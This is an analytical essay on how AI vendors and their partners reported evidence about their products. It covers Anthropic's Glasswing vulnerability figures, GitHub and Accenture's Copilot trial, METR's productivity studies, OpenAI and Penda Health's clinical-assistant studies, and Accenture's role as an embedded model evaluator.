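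The low number of repairs made some people suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Schneier wrote that there was "something fishy" about the data and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. But slow repairs are weak evidence that the flaws are false, because many maintainers are volunteers and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Tom's Hardware reported that the Linux kernel's security mailing list was receiving five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week, and that most were valid but many were duplicates.

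Garrity doubted Anthropic's claim that over 90% of reviewed findings were real, because the ledger held 245 withdrawn findings and only 202 repaired ones. That comparison doesn't show the claim is wrong, since Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and issues a new hash, or when the flaw turns out to be already known. Garrity also found that the dashboard reported 421 repairs while the ledger listed 202, which is harder to dismiss. Some of the gap may be repaired flaws whose details were still secret, but Anthropic should be able to explain it. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which has its own reason to find fault because it sells competing information about vulnerabilities.

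In November, Anthropic reported fewer disclosures than in October, after it found that many were duplicates. Publishing that correction counts in its favour, though it also means the earlier totals were too high.

The 94% confirmation rate also calls for caution. Anthropic hired the six reviewing firms, and what a paid evaluator may publish is open to dispute. The firms' count of real findings includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers will never fix. Anthropic advises readers to treat fixes as the more reliable measure. It also sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without an outside check, some because maintainers had asked for them.

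### The partners as witnesses

At launch, the partners praised the model but gave few measurements. *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing for cyber defence* (Tarre, 2026) reprinted statements from six of them. Microsoft reported "substantial improvements" on its own security benchmark but gave no scores. Palo Alto Networks said the model had found complex flaws that earlier models missed entirely. None of the six gave a count of flaws or a rate of false alarms.

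Most of the partners had something to gain. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to the model through their cloud services. Amazon and Google were also major investors in Anthropic, a fact the announcement did not mention. The Linux Foundation received $2.5 million of Anthropic's donations to pass on to open-source security projects. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and customers buy more of these when they fear more attacks. CrowdStrike wrote in *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) that its assessment of the model confirmed that such AI works better with threat intelligence, visibility across a whole business and rapid enforcement, all of which CrowdStrike sells.

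Early access was valuable because a partner could repair its products before its competitors knew what to look for. A company that hoped to receive the next model early had little reason to say this one was disappointing. The partners would probably have issued much the same statements if Mythos Preview had been only slightly better than earlier models, so the statements provide little evidence that it was much better.

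On the other hand, much of the partners' code is private, so only they could confirm that a flaw in it was real and judge how much it mattered. Reporting hundreds of serious flaws in one's own products is also embarrassing, which makes such reports more believable than praise. In May Anthropic reported that the partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them that serious, and its team thought there were fewer false positives than with human testers. Anthropic gave no confirmation rate for the 10,000, so it is unclear whether that total would shrink on review, as the total for Anthropic's own findings did.

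Fixes to the partners' products are better evidence because their customers can see them. Palo Alto Networks' latest release at the time contained more than five times as many fixes as usual. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counted the high- and critical-severity flaws published by 21 major software organisations. The total for June 2026 was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the announcement. It cautioned that interest in finding flaws had also grown, and OpenAI had a similar programme by then, so the increase can't all be credited to Mythos Preview.

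The partners were therefore good judges of whether the model found real flaws, and their later repairs are good evidence that it did. They were much less able to judge whether it was far better than its rivals, which they could have known only by running other models on the same code. Schneier flatly denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The best evidence against him is AISI's simulation, but it tested attacks on a network, not searches through code.

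Since October 2026, qualified security professionals have been able to apply to use a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which makes the comparison easier to run. Most of these professionals have no part in Anthropic's announcements.

### What officials did with the claims

When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it was already discussing the model with American officials, and it wrote in the announcement that such capabilities gave the United States and its allies another reason to keep a decisive lead in AI. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Department of Defense, which had designated it a supply-chain risk. ITPro observed that partnering with so many large technology companies could give Anthropic more leverage over the government, and that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Apple had backed its legal challenge. An impressive security model was therefore useful to Anthropic politically as well as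 commercially. In June, after several weeks of work with the American government and others, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations.

*Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities* (2026), published by Thailand's national computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, reported that researchers had identified 6,202 high or critical vulnerabilities in open-source projects. Anthropic had described that number as the model's own estimate, and reviewers had confirmed the rating for only 62% of the vulnerabilities they had checked. A security team that planned its staffing around the 6,202 figure would have expected far more urgent work than was likely to arrive.

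Britain's AISI tested Mythos Preview itself before advising anyone. It recommended regular security updates, strong access controls, sound configuration and thorough logging. These measures would benefit an organisation however many serious flaws the model had found.

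## GitHub Copilot at Accenture: a randomised trial announced by vendor and customer

In May 2024, GitHub and Accenture made a joint claim about GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code as a programmer types. They had better evidence than the partners who endorsed Mythos Preview at its launch, who offered almost no measurements, because they had run a randomised trial. Keen programmers tend to pick up new tools first, so a simple comparison of users with non-users partly measures keenness. A randomised trial assigns the tool by lottery, so the two groups otherwise differ only by chance.

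GitHub, which Microsoft owns, runs a website where programmers store and review code. Accenture is a consultancy that builds and maintains software for other companies. It later became Anthropic's commercial partner and an evaluator for the company. Microsoft stood to sell more Copilot subscriptions, and Accenture could tell clients that its programmers worked faster.

### 55% faster at one task

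The best-known figure for how much Copilot speeds up programming predates the Accenture trial. In mid-2022, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript, an experiment they describe in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023). Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or GitHub. Pay ranged from $20 to $160 depending on speed. Thirty-five people finished in each group. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161, a reduction of 55.8%. The 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) was 21% to 89%.

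Peng and colleagues acknowledged that the benefit might differ on other tasks and that they had not studied code quality. Their figure became better known than those cautions. According to *Vibe Coding*, every later study of a broader group of programmers has found a smaller gain.

GitHub announced the Accenture trial in *Research* (2024), whose first paragraph cited the company's earlier laboratory finding that Copilot made coding 55% faster. A trade-press article, DevClass' *GitHub research reports high Copilot satisfaction from enterprise devs* (2024), then attributed that finding to the Accenture research, although GitHub had reported no coding times from Accenture.

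### What the announcement included

GitHub reported three gains in output at Accenture. Programmers with Copilot submitted 8.69% more *pull requests*, sets of code changes that they propose for colleagues to review. The *merge rate*, the share of pull requests that colleagues accept into the main program, rose by 15%. Successful *builds*, in which the code compiles and passes automated checks, rose by 84%. In a survey, 90% of programmers said they felt more fulfilled in their jobs with Copilot and 95% said they enjoyed coding more. GitHub did not say how many people took part, when the trial ran or how uncertain the figures were.

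Those details came later, in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025), which analysed trials of Copilot at Microsoft, Accenture and a large, unnamed electronics manufacturer. Two of the six authors work at Microsoft. According to MIT Sloan, Demirer, an economist at MIT, emphasised that the companies designed and ran the trials and the researchers analysed the data.

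The Accenture trial ran from July to December 2023 with 320 programmers in the company's Southeast Asian offices. About 61% got Copilot access and a training session, and their managers encouraged them to use the tool. The table compares GitHub's figures with the paper's main estimates for Accenture alone. The standard errors in brackets measure how far an estimate typically differs from the true value by chance, and the true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

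| Measure at Accenture | GitHub, May 2024 | Cui and colleagues, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | +8.69% | +17.94% (18.72) |
| Merge rate | +15% | not reported |
| Commits (saved changes to code) | not reported | −4.48% (21.88) |
| All builds | not reported | +92.40% (26.78) |
| Successful builds | +84% | not reported |
| Share of builds that succeeded | not reported | −17.40% (7.12) |

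The last two rows describe the same builds. Before the trial, about 51% of the control group's builds succeeded, so at that rate a programmer who made 100 builds would have had 51 successes and 49 failures. By Cui and colleagues' estimates, Copilot would have raised the total to about 192 and cut the success rate to about 42%, which gives 81 successes and 111 failures. Successful builds would have risen by about 59%, and failed ones would have more than doubled. GitHub's 84% presumably came from a different calculation, but it also leaves out the failed builds.

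GitHub took the rise in successful builds as evidence of higher quality and concluded that Copilot "doesn't sacrifice quality for speed". Counting successful builds requires knowing which builds failed, so GitHub could have published the success rate too. Readers who knew that this rate had fallen would not have concluded that quality had improved, although the fall is only weak evidence that quality declined. Cui and colleagues suggest that programmers may have accepted Copilot's suggestions and then built the program to check for errors, and a failed build on a programmer's own machine does little harm.

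GitHub left out the uncertainty in its figure for the gain in pull requests, though it did not exaggerate the gain, since the later paper's estimate is twice as large. *The Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, a preview of the research, gave a range of 7.51% to 8.69% for Accenture, depending on the method, and described its estimates as "not very precise". GitHub published the top of the range to two decimal places. Accenture's programmers averaged 0.13 pull requests a week before the trial, so an increase of 8.69% is one extra pull request per programmer about every 88 weeks. With so few pull requests, a handful of productive people could change the result considerably.

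The adoption figures also depend on which programmers the analyst counts. GitHub reported that over 80% of participants adopted Copilot, counting from the day a programmer received a licence. That probably leaves out people who could have signed up and never did. In Cui and colleagues' data, about 62% of those offered Copilot had adopted it by the end of the trial.

### The 26% and the trial that Accenture abandoned

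Cui and colleagues estimate that Copilot raised completed pull requests by 26.08% across the three companies, with a standard error of 10.3 points. The data cover 4,867 programmers and are compatible with a true gain of about 6% to 46%. For Accenture alone, the range is from a loss of about 19% to a gain of 55%, so that trial by itself does not establish that pull requests rose. The abstract of the journal version, *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, says that "results vary across experiments".

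The large total also offers limited reassurance because the combined estimate depends mostly on Microsoft's own trial. Cui and colleagues gave more weight to the more precise trials, and by their published standard errors Microsoft's trial gets about 64% of the weight. The unnamed manufacturer employed over 60% of the programmers, but its trial gets only about 6% because nearly everyone there got Copilot within six weeks. Without Microsoft's trial, the other two give a combined gain of 24% with a standard error of 17 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

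The 26% applies to people who started using Copilot because the company offered it to them. A manager deciding whether to buy licences might care more about the effect of the offer. At Microsoft and Accenture combined, being offered Copilot raised pull requests by about 4.7% in the first months, with a standard error of 3.6. This effect was smaller partly because many programmers hadn't yet tried Copilot.

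An appendix to the paper describes an earlier Accenture trial, which began in April 2023. Accenture laid off 19,000 employees that month, including 42% of the programmers taking part, and abandoned the trial. Microsoft had not logged complete data on Copilot use, so Cui and colleagues had to assume that nobody in the control group had it before October. On that assumption, programmers who used Copilot completed 39% fewer pull requests, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Adding this trial to the others lowers the overall estimate from 26% to 21%.

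The layoffs were a good reason to abandon the first trial, and its result is too noisy to count for much. But GitHub's announcement didn't mention it, so readers did not know that Accenture had run two trials or that the first pointed the other way. The announced 84% rise in successful builds makes sense only for the second trial, since total builds rose by about 12% in the first.

### Choosing the measure afterwards

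If a tool has no effect and a company tracks six unrelated measures of its programmers' work, each measure has an even chance of coming out slightly favourable. At least one will do so about 98% of the time, and at least three about 66% of the time, which is enough for an announcement like GitHub's. Measures of the same programmers' work overlap, so the true chances are lower, but the company would still have a good chance of finding something to announce. If it reported only statistically significant gains, the chance of finding at least one among six unrelated measures would fall to about 14%.

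A company can also choose among methods for a single measure. Cui and colleagues estimate that Copilot's effect on pull requests at Accenture is 9% if they count everyone who was offered it, 18% by their preferred method, and 53% if they compare programmers before and after they adopted it, whatever their reason for adopting it. They prefer the 18% because it relies on the random assignment. A marketing department could have accurately reported the 53% instead.

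Medical researchers call it outcome switching when a team replaces its planned main measure after seeing the results. Nobody can say whether GitHub did this, because no public plan existed. Cui and colleagues state that the trials were not pre-registered, and explain that the companies had run them for their own business decisions. Peng (2024) filed *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work* in the American Economic Association's registry on 7 October 2024, ten months after the Accenture trial ended and almost five months after GitHub announced the results.

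The late entry added the size of each group at Accenture (193 programmers with access and 123 without). It also lists the build success rate among six primary outcomes, which shows that GitHub left out a measure the researchers considered important. But it does not rank the six outcomes or include an analysis plan, and the merge rate is not among them. It dates the end of the intervention to May 2023, before the second Accenture trial had begun, and does not mention the first trial. An entry filed in April 2023 would have put the abandoned trial on the public record. It could also have named pull requests as the main measure, in which case GitHub would have had to lead with a gain that might be zero.

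### METR's trials

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, does not sell coding tools. A surprising result would bring it attention, whether it showed a large speed-up or a slowdown. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's trial of 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

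Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The programmers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% cut, and machine-learning experts 38%.

Participants in Peng and colleagues' experiment instead underestimated their gain, putting it at 35% when the measured figure was 55.8%. Readers therefore can't correct self-reports by subtracting a fixed amount, and the 26 minutes a day that British officials reported saving with Microsoft 365 Copilot could be too high or too low.

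METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones. Neither result was statistically significant, and METR called the data an unreliable guide to the true effect.

Some programmers declined to take part in the experiment because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long any one task took. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger than it had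 measured, because most of these problems would lead it to underestimate the gains. It is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, fixed tasks, and assigning each programmer, instead of each task, to the AI or no-AI group.

METR published data from both trials. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), by an outside analyst, used the data to estimate speed-ups of 5% to 25%, depending on the context. Outside analysts cannot do the same for the Copilot trials, because the registry entry lists no public data.

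### How all the results can be right

The studies' results are further apart than their headline percentages, because some of the percentages measure time and others measure output. A programmer who needs 55.8% less time per task could finish 126% more tasks in the same hours. Cui and colleagues found a 26% increase in pull requests, about a fifth of that. In METR's study, tasks took 19% longer, which amounts to 16% fewer tasks in the same hours.

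A difference in tasks could explain the first gap. If programmers spent about 37% of their week on work like the web server task, and Copilot sped up only that work, a 55.8% time saving on it would raise their total output by 26%. Programmers also review colleagues' code, attend meetings and work out what clients want, and the Copilot of 2022 and 2023 gave little help with those tasks.

Experience probably matters too. At Microsoft, Copilot raised the output of more recent hires by 27% to 39%, depending on the measure, and that of longer-serving programmers by 8% to 13%, although the differences were mostly not statistically significant. The programmers in METR's study had worked on their projects for five years on average, and those projects averaged over a million lines of code, so the programmers already knew much of the information an assistant could provide. Their tools were newer than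 the Copilot that Microsoft and Accenture tested, so outdated tools can't explain why they did worse.

A programmer who splits one job into two pull requests raises the count without doing more work, and AI can make code longer without making it do more. Becker and colleagues avoided these problems by defining each task before randomly assigning it. Pull requests have the advantage that companies record them automatically for thousands of people doing their normal jobs.

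### Measured productivity in late 2026

The tools have changed so much that neither the 55% nor the 19% is a good guide to current ones. Programmers now hand whole tasks to AI agents, and the reported gains are large. In a May survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, possibly because they knew about the earlier gap between what programmers believed and what was measured. Epoch AI examined the public code of OpenAI's Codex and found a small but growing share of days on which one contributor produced more than an experienced programmer could in 24 hours unaided. It used AI models to estimate those hours.

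Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, but calculates that coding agents have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree.

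The most informative large study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub as they adopted successive generations of AI coding tools. Programmers who had adopted all of them, up to agents that work unattended, wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code as before. They made 2.8 times as many commits and 2.5 times as many pull requests, but only 1.3 times as many releases, the finished versions that users can install. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller gains at later stages to the steps that people still do, such as reviewing code. They also found more new applications in online stores but no increase in how much people used them.

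Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter with a similar programmer from a year earlier instead of running a randomised trial, and adopters may have been starting busier projects anyway. Two of the three researchers also worked on the Copilot trials, and the study relies partly on Microsoft's internal data. Those ties matter less here than in the 2024 announcement because the researchers published the unflattering measures alongside the flattering ones. A company with the same data could accurately announce a 17-fold gain or a 30% one, depending on which measure it chose.

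Even the merge rate, which GitHub called "an excellent measure of code quality", depends on who merges the code. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) examines the effects of an American export-control order that cut off Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026. Most Fable 5 users switched to a model that scored about 11 points lower on a standard coding test. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by a statistically insignificant 1.4 percentage points.

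The merge rate had little room to rise, since over 90% of these programmers' pull requests were already merged within a week. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, Hua found that authors had merged 95% themselves, usually without anyone else's approval. Accenture's pull requests pass through several stages of review before they reach a client's software, so a 15% rise in the merge rate could mean more there. GitHub didn't say who had approved Accenture's pull requests or what the merge rate had been before.

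## Penda Health and OpenAI: a partner study followed by an independent trial

In early 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, tested an AI assistant for clinicians. They collected evidence on clinicians' mistakes and on patients' recovery, and led their announcement with the findings on mistakes. Reviewers can find mistakes in a clinic's records fairly quickly, but learning whether patients recovered takes longer and costs more. A different team, with a different funder, then ran a randomised trial in the same clinics and made patients' recovery its main measure.

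### 16% fewer diagnostic errors

Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's supervised internship, treat most of Penda's patients. Penda built its assistant, AI Consult, to check their work while leaving every decision to them. Several times during a visit, it sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The officer then sees a green tick if the model finds nothing wrong, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, or a red pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

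*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Some clinicians left before the start, so 57 had it and 49 did not. OpenAI selected 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to read the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits. The physicians did not know which clinicians had the tool. They scored each visit from 1 to 5 on several aspects of care, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

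From March onwards, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The paper's figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%. *Editor's Pick*, a comment from the University of California, San Francisco, warned that the high baseline rates and a non-standard way of measuring errors may have inflated the reductions.

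OpenAI described this as a study of 39,849 visits, but the two groups in the paper add up to 39,579. The extra 270 look like a harmless typing mistake, because the AI group has 20,859 visits in OpenAI's announcement and 20,589 in the paper. It matters more that physicians rated only 5,666 visits, probably about 3,400 of them from the period that produced the 16% and 13% figures.

The physicians often disagreed about whether a treatment error had occurred. Two of them independently rated 1,387 of the visits, and their agreement was 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement tends to make the difference between two groups look smaller, so it probably did not create the improvement.

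Clinicians with AI Consult also wrote longer notes, and the physician reviewers saw only the notes. If a clinician asked about a symptom but did not record the answer, a reviewer might have rated the visit lower. AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill such gaps, so some of the improvement may reflect more complete notes rather than better care.

Penda's managers also contributed to the result. In March they began coaching the clinicians who had the tool and telling each one how they ranked against colleagues at acting on red alerts. In February, before the coaching, diagnostic errors were only 6% lower and treatment errors 4% lower, and neither difference was statistically significant. The headline figures therefore reflect both the tool and considerable attention from managers. Korom and colleagues state in their abstract that the results required this effort.

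### Errors in the notes and patients who get better

An *intermediate measure* records a step toward the result people want, which is the *final outcome*. Here the intermediate measure is the errors that physicians found in the notes, and the final outcome is patients' recovery. Fewer errors in the notes will help patients only if they reflect better care and that care changes who recovers.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested the first of these links at two clinics in Nigeria, where health workers received advice from a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Academic physicians who read the notes afterwards preferred the treatment plans written with AI, but a reviewer can't tell from notes alone whether a patient was treated better or only described better. Physicians at the clinics saw little or no improvement in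 diagnosis or treatment. Abaluck and colleagues also ran laboratory tests and found no significant increase in detection of the conditions they tested for.

Penda's own data show how weak the link between treatment errors and patient outcomes can be. Physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without AI, yet only 4.3% of the patients who answered a follow-up call after a visit without AI said they were not feeling better. If those patients were typical, more than nine in ten of the treatment errors happened to people who felt better within about a week. Many illnesses seen in primary care clear up regardless of treatment.

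Among patients whose clinicians had AI Consult, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients whose clinicians did not have it. If the tool made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 23% of the time. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that their study was too small to detect such a difference. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

Patients' own reports have problems too. Korom and colleagues found that patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere after receiving inappropriate medicines (7.9%) than after receiving only appropriate ones (12.3%), presumably because people who expect medicine are satisfied when they get it. A tool that prevented needless prescriptions might therefore lead more patients to seek care elsewhere.

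OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) leads with the finding that clinicians with the tool made fewer errors. It gives the patients' results near the end, after a survey in which every responding clinician with the tool said it had improved their care, though it states plainly that the difference between the patient groups was not significant. The paper's abstract mentions the survey but omits the patients' results. News coverage followed the same order. TIME reported that the error reductions applied to 20,000 visits with the tool, several times the number that physicians had rated.

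### Who gained and what they disclosed

Ten of the paper's 18 authors worked for Penda, seven for OpenAI and one for Nairobi County. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis and reporting. The paper discloses all of this, and the announcement states that OpenAI gave financial support and advised on the tool's development. The partners released their analysis code, the full instructions given to the model and the forms the physicians used. They reasonably withheld the patients' records to protect privacy, so outsiders can't recalculate the 16%.

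OpenAI wanted to sell to hospitals, and in January 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Healthcare. HIT Consultant (2026) listed the reduction in errors at Penda among the evidence for the product. By that summer OpenAI had also launched a version for individual clinicians. Penda gains if patients and insurers believe its care is unusually good, and it can license AI Consult to others.

Penda's earlier safety check is a reason to prefer outside reviewers. OpenAI's announcement repeats that Penda's staff audited 100 outputs from a previous version of the tool and found none harmful. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reports that trained physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024, before the new version existed, and found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of them. At that rate, the chance of finding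 no harmful outputs in a sample of 100 would be about 1 in 3,500, so the two sets of reviewers probably used different standards. Three of Penda's staff, including Korom, deserve credit for co-writing the later review and helping to publish the worse figure.

### The trial

PATH (2025), a non-profit global health organisation, announced a randomised trial of AI Consult on 11 March 2025, while the first study was still running. PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025) summarised the protocol that same month. The trial mainly aimed to learn whether fewer patients would return with unresolved problems or need emergency care, and researchers would contact patients 3 and 14 days after their visits. The first patient enrolled on 22 April. The team could not easily have switched to a more flattering measure afterwards, because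 the plan was already public.

The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and PATH sponsored it. Researchers from Kenyan institutes and the University of Birmingham worked on it with three Penda staff. It is registered in the Pan-African Clinical Trials Registry as 202502499779176. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in June 2026 in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*.

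They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as a return with unresolved symptoms, unplanned care at a higher level, or a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as failures without knowing which officers had the tool.

| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues (trial) |
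|---|---|---|
| Funder | OpenAI | Gates Foundation |
| Clinicians | 106 | 103 |
| Visits analysed | 39,579 | 9,347 |
| Visits whose notes physicians rated | 5,666 | 2,000 |
| Physicians' ratings with AI | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | 74% higher odds of an appropriate diagnosis, 71% higher odds of an appropriate treatment plan |
| Patients' results | Not feeling better at 8 days: 3.8% with AI, 4.3% without | Treatment failure by 14 days: 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without |

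The trial supported the first study's claim about notes. Different physicians, chosen by a team that OpenAI did not pay, also preferred the records of clinicians who had AI Consult. However, the trial found no clear benefit to patients. The officers with the tool were also no better at several tasks, such as prescribing antibiotics correctly, diagnosing high blood pressure or spotting malnutrition in children. An analysis that was not planned in advance found that spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, while the model cost 4 cents.

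Treatment failed slightly more often with the tool (102 of 4,693 patients) than without it (94 of 4,654), but after adjusting for the clinic and the officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The adjustment makes sense because the two groups of officers saw patients in different places, so the raw totals would be misleading if some clinics have sicker patients. At the Pipeline clinic, officers without the tool saw 585 patients and those with it saw 90, while at Zimmerman the numbers were 401 and 1,088.

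The confidence interval ran from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the adjusted result could still be due to chance. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), an NPR story, reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures and said the decrease was not statistically significant. It didn't mention that the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

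### How far the trial should move belief

The trial was large enough to detect only a large benefit. Agweyu and colleagues chose its size by assuming that the tool would halve failures, from 2% of patients to 1%. They attribute the imprecise result partly to a lower failure rate than expected, but the control group's rate was 2.0%, as they had assumed. The main problem was that they assumed such a large effect. If failures fell by only 13%, as treatment errors did in the first study, a trial with otherwise identical assumptions would need roughly 130,000 patients. Bilal Mateen of PATH, the trial's senior author, told NPR that it would take about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference.

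Likelihood ratios are more informative here than "not significant". Based on the adjusted estimate and its interval, the trial's result is about eight times as probable if the tool does nothing for patients as it is if the tool halves treatment failures. But it is about 2.5 times as probable if the tool cuts failures by 13% as it is if the tool does nothing. The result is therefore strong evidence against a dramatic benefit and weaker evidence for a small one. This assumes the adjustment is sound. Without it, the result would lean slightly against the tool.

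The trial may have underestimated how useful the tool can be, for two reasons. Officers got no extra incentive to use it, and they fully followed only about a fifth of the 1,000 red alerts that the expert panel reviewed. The trial also began four days after the first study ended, in the same network, so many of the same clinicians probably took part. Korom and colleagues had found that clinicians with AI Consult learned to avoid mistakes before any alert appeared. If the trial randomly assigned some of those clinicians to its control group, they may have kept their better habits.

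Even the trial's own publicity began with the intermediate measure, clinicians' decisions. The University of Birmingham used the headline *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* and reported directly below it that patients' outcomes did not differ significantly. Mateen called the findings "reassuring but also sobering".

### Why this trial could happen

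Penda let outside researchers randomise its staff and telephone its patients, although an unfavourable result could have hurt its reputation. Its electronic records software made the experiment easier because it could switch the tool on or off for each officer's login. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, so nobody had to ask OpenAI to pay for a test that might undercut its announcement.

GPT-4o was also commercially available, so the researchers could study it without special permission. Outside scientists cannot do the same with the protein-design model that OpenAI built for Retro.

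The trial was more independent of OpenAI than of Penda. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for AI Consult, but Agweyu and colleagues state that OpenAI had no part in the trial's design, analysis or publication. Penda's staff helped extract the trial's data, and two of them, Korom and Kiptinness, hold stock options in Penda. The trial's paper discloses the options, but the first study, on which both were lead authors, does not mention them, though the two may not have held them at the time.

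Fortune (2026) reported in January that the Gates Foundation, which funded the trial, had jointly committed $50 million with OpenAI to bring AI tools to 1,000 African clinics by 2028. The trial's paper was then under review. Agweyu and colleagues state that the funder had no role in the research, and the foundation could not have altered an outcome that PATH had published ten months earlier. A future trial with the same funder would need a closer look.

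PATH considered enlarging the trial to measure serious events such as deaths and hospital admissions, and hired two outside academics to work out how many patients that would take. Their estimate was more than 100,000, and the partners decided not to enlarge the trial. Agweyu and colleagues have promised to deposit the anonymised notes, the model's advice and the patients' outcomes in a public repository within a year of publication. Other statisticians could then check how much of the 23% depends on the adjustment for clinics.

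## Accenture and Anthropic: a commercial partner as evaluator

Outsiders tested OpenAI's model at Penda without funding from OpenAI. Anthropic chose an evaluator with closer ties to the developer: on 18 September 2026 it named Accenture, the consultancy from the Copilot trials and one of Anthropic's biggest business partners, as the first firm to evaluate its models from inside the company.

Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty's evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. They will try to provoke models into misbehaving (red-teaming), assess whether the models' aims match their developers' intentions, and test the safeguards against misuse. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Stanciuc (2026) reported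 in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly.

Accenture also uses Claude and installs it for clients. In December 2025 Anthropic announced that the two companies were forming a joint business group, that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude, and that tens of thousands of its programmers would get the coding tool Claude Code. TechInformed reported that the group includes engineers who build Claude into clients' systems, and quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling this the company's largest deployment.

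Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading after the September announcement, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story. Accenture is worth several times $14 billion, and a 7% rise on about $14 billion would already match the $1 billion it expects to spend. Prices in extended trading often don't last, but investors evidently thought the appointment was valuable, so Accenture has something to lose if Anthropic ends it.

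### Anthropic's reasons

Outside testers usually see a model when it is finished or nearly so. Evaluators who work inside a company can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about its release and question the staff. Anthropic argues that this access lets evaluators check whether it keeps its safety commitments, find its blind spots and report incidents. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it added that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help attackers or is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show that information to evaluators, who then publish their conclusions.

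Anthropic says it chose Accenture because a firm that installs AI for businesses and governments understands how they use it. That experience helps with some of the work. Someone who has set up Claude at a bank knows which systems it can reach there and what the staff let it do unsupervised, so they can design more realistic tests of Claude's safeguards. The experience is probably less useful for judging a partly trained model's goals.

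Accenture's experience with Claude also comes from the same work that creates its commercial tie to Anthropic. Any consultancy that has installed Claude widely earns money from it, so Anthropic could not have found one with that experience and no commercial tie. But it could have asked Accenture's consultants for advice and given the evaluation to somebody else.

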